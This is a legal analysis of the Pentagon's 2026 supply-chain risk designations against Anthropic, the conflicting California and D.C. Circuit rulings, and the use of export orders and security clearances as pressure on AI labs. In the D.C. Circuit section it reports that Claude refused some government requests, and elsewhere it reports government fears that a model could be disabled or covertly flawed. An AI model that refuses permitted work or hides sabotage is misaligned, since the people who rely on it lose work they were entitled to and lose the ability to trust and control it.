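Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3 under two laws with similar names and purposes. One of them, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, applies to the Defense Department's national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.

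Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. The statute normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond before the decision, but an agency can postpone these steps for an urgent national security reason, and Hegseth found that there was one.

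Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Contractors could still use Claude elsewhere, so the order was much narrower than Hegseth's post.

Because different courts hear challenges under the two laws, Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over the military's AI suppliers during a war. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon work but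 could sell to other agencies.

### The California ruling

Lin's August ruling set aside the section 3252 designation. She held that the law is aimed at covert sabotage and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary.

In the Pentagon's risk assessment, a four-page memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deploys it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before deployment. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model and that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company.

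Officials' other actions made this argument hard to accept. In threatening to use the Defense Production Act, they treated the company as essential. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, White House officials discussed working with the company on the model, and news outlets reported that the NSA had started using it.

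Lin also held that the measures violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and she noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers.

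The damage went well beyond the Pentagon contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had an incentive to estimate high, and Lin's injunction came before anyone could check the figure.

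### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by 2 to 1. Judge Katsas, who wrote the decision against reviewing individual clearance revocations, *Lee v. Garland*, wrote for the majority. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that he read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic had manipulated the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent, but section 4713 did not require any.

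The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved the problem. Lin had said that one of these cases, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model.

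Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended the contract without labeling the company a threat to national security. The majority answered that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the ban. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of every system that used Claude. Because the government needed to act quickly, the majority reasoned, Anthropic could respond afterwards.

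Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious interference and should carry a similar meaning. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked, even if the restrictions were lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

Henderson's reading of the list is better, because "otherwise" normally introduces another example of the same kind of thing. The majority has a fair counterargument, since Congress wrote "any person" in the newer law instead of the older law's "adversary", which suggests it wanted a broader power. But the majority's reading has no obvious limit. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review points out that ordinary software companies could qualify too, because they can send updates or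 cut off customers who don't pay.

The two courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute, reasoning that it had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years. The timing supports this view, because Hegseth's ultimatum threatening the designation came two days before Amodei's public refusal. But newspapers had been reporting the dispute since January, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons its risk had grown. The Pentagon probably wanted to drop Anthropic because of the contract dispute, but the public criticism better explains why officials tried to stop unrelated companies from dealing with Anthropic.

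Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

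In the meantime, the ban still applies to contractors through contract clauses that forbid using Claude "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether these clauses allow a contractor to use accounting software built on Claude. Some firms may choose to remove Claude entirely to be safe, which would do much of what Hegseth's unlawful post had demanded.

The government is also using supply-chain powers against foreign developers. In *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026), two lawyers describe the government's restrictions on the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that these powers are becoming more important.

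### The three tools side by side

The table compares a clearance revocation under the usual rules with the export order and section 4713 designation that officials applied to Anthropic.

| | Export order | Supply-chain designation | Clearance revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Defense Secretary, after advice from procurement and technology officials | The agency responsible for the clearance, or the president |
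| Notice | Apparently none | Normally 30 days; Anthropic had a three-day ultimatum | Reasons and usually a hearing for an employee, often after a suspension; no required hearing for a company |
| What stops | Foreign nationals' access to the models; in practice, everyone's | Use in Pentagon systems and in contractors' Pentagon work | Access to classified information, and classified contracts if the company loses its own clearance |
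| Who is hurt | Customers everywhere and foreign staff | The company, its military users and contractors | Cleared staff and the projects that need them |
| How fast | Immediately | Immediately for new work; 180 days to remove existing products | Immediately, if officials suspend access first |
| What a court can review | Constitutional claims and little else | The legal definition, the procedure and constitutional claims, with much deference | Seldom the reasons in an individual case; judges have reviewed company-wide orders, but appeals are pending |
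| How it ends | Commerce withdraws it, here after 18 days | The Pentagon withdraws it or a court strikes it down; still in force in late November | The agency restores access, or the employee reapplies after a year |

Courts can do little about an export order because the 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging agency decisions. A lab could argue that a license requirement for its model restricts speech, as Daniel Bernstein did over encryption code in the 1990s. But Bernstein's case took years, and Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks by negotiating.

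The export order was the strongest of the three tools because it stopped the company's sales to everyone and Commerce could end it at any time, which gives a lab a strong reason to bargain. The Pentagon's designation did lasting damage but did not get the government the contract terms it wanted. Once Hegseth imposed it, Anthropic had less to lose by refusing.

### How much clearances would have added

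Revoking Anthropic's clearances would have added little to either the export orders or the procurement bans. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Even if all of that work had required clearances, losing it would have cost Anthropic at most a twentieth of the $2 billion or more it expected to lose from the bans. The true share is uncertain because agencies also bought Claude through other companies' platforms, but the gap is large.

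Revoking clearances would also have interfered with the Pentagon's own plans. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the military found a replacement. Anthropic could not easily have supported classified systems with staff who had lost their clearances.

A procurement ban can lead to the loss of a facility clearance, as can a contract termination under NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum. Losing a clearance does not lead to a procurement ban, because a lab without a clearance can still sell unclassified products to the government.

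Revocation attracts little attention, which is its main advantage for an official. Anthropic's customers, competitors' employees, former judges and retired military officers learned of the designation within days, and many filed briefs supporting the company. An ordinary revocation case against one security engineer would be private, so revocation is more useful for pressuring a particular person than for forcing a large company to change its products.

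### When revocation would matter most

The threat of losing clearances is much stronger against a company that depends on classified work. If a small AI developer had annual sales of $50 million, $30 million of it from classified contracts, suspending all its clearances would put 60 percent of its income at risk at once, while it would still have to pay its engineers. A procurement ban could do the same harm, but the company could challenge the ban by arguing that it didn't meet the statute's definition or that officials skipped required steps. Employees could contest their clearance suspensions only one at a time, before the executive branch.

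Even then, the government would have to do without the work unless another supplier was ready. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, but a developer whose model no competitor can match is in a stronger position, however much of its revenue comes from classified work.

The other serious weakness is a rule that only cleared engineers may guard a lab's weights. Revoking their clearances would leave the lab's most valuable files unguarded, and even a company rich enough to survive months of lost revenue could not leave them that way for as long.

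An export order could also reduce the number of engineers guarding a lab's weights. In the earlier example, the lab has 60 of these engineers and needs 35 to cover every shift. If 20 of them were foreign nationals without green cards and Commerce barred them from the weights, the other 40 could still cover every shift, whether or not they held clearances. Clearance suspensions would leave the lab short only if it had also agreed that the engineers guarding its weights must be cleared.

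An export order combined with clearance revocations would be hard to fight, because each decision would look ordinary by itself. Commerce could cite the risk of foreign access, and the clearance agency could cite a few individual files. The lab would need to show that officials had coordinated the decisions, probably without being allowed to see the files.

### Evidence of threats to lab staff's clearances

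The Anthropic dispute is the most likely place to find a threat to revoke a clearance, because the company held a Top Secret facility clearance and was in open conflict with the department that had granted it. Trump's and Hegseth's posts of February 27 do not mention clearances, and neither does Lin's account of the February 24 meeting, where Hegseth threatened a designation and use of the Defense Production Act.

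The clearance helped Anthropic in court, where Lin cited the 18 months of vetting as evidence that the Pentagon had known about the two restrictions and trusted the company anyway. But the clearance did not prevent the designation, so passing the government's checks may not protect a lab in a later dispute.

No public evidence shows that officials in these cases withdrew a lab employee's clearance or threatened to. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a private warning might not come out in a procurement lawsuit, and an engineer who lost access might have good reasons to keep quiet. The closest known case is SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company whose staff lost their clearances because of whom it employed.
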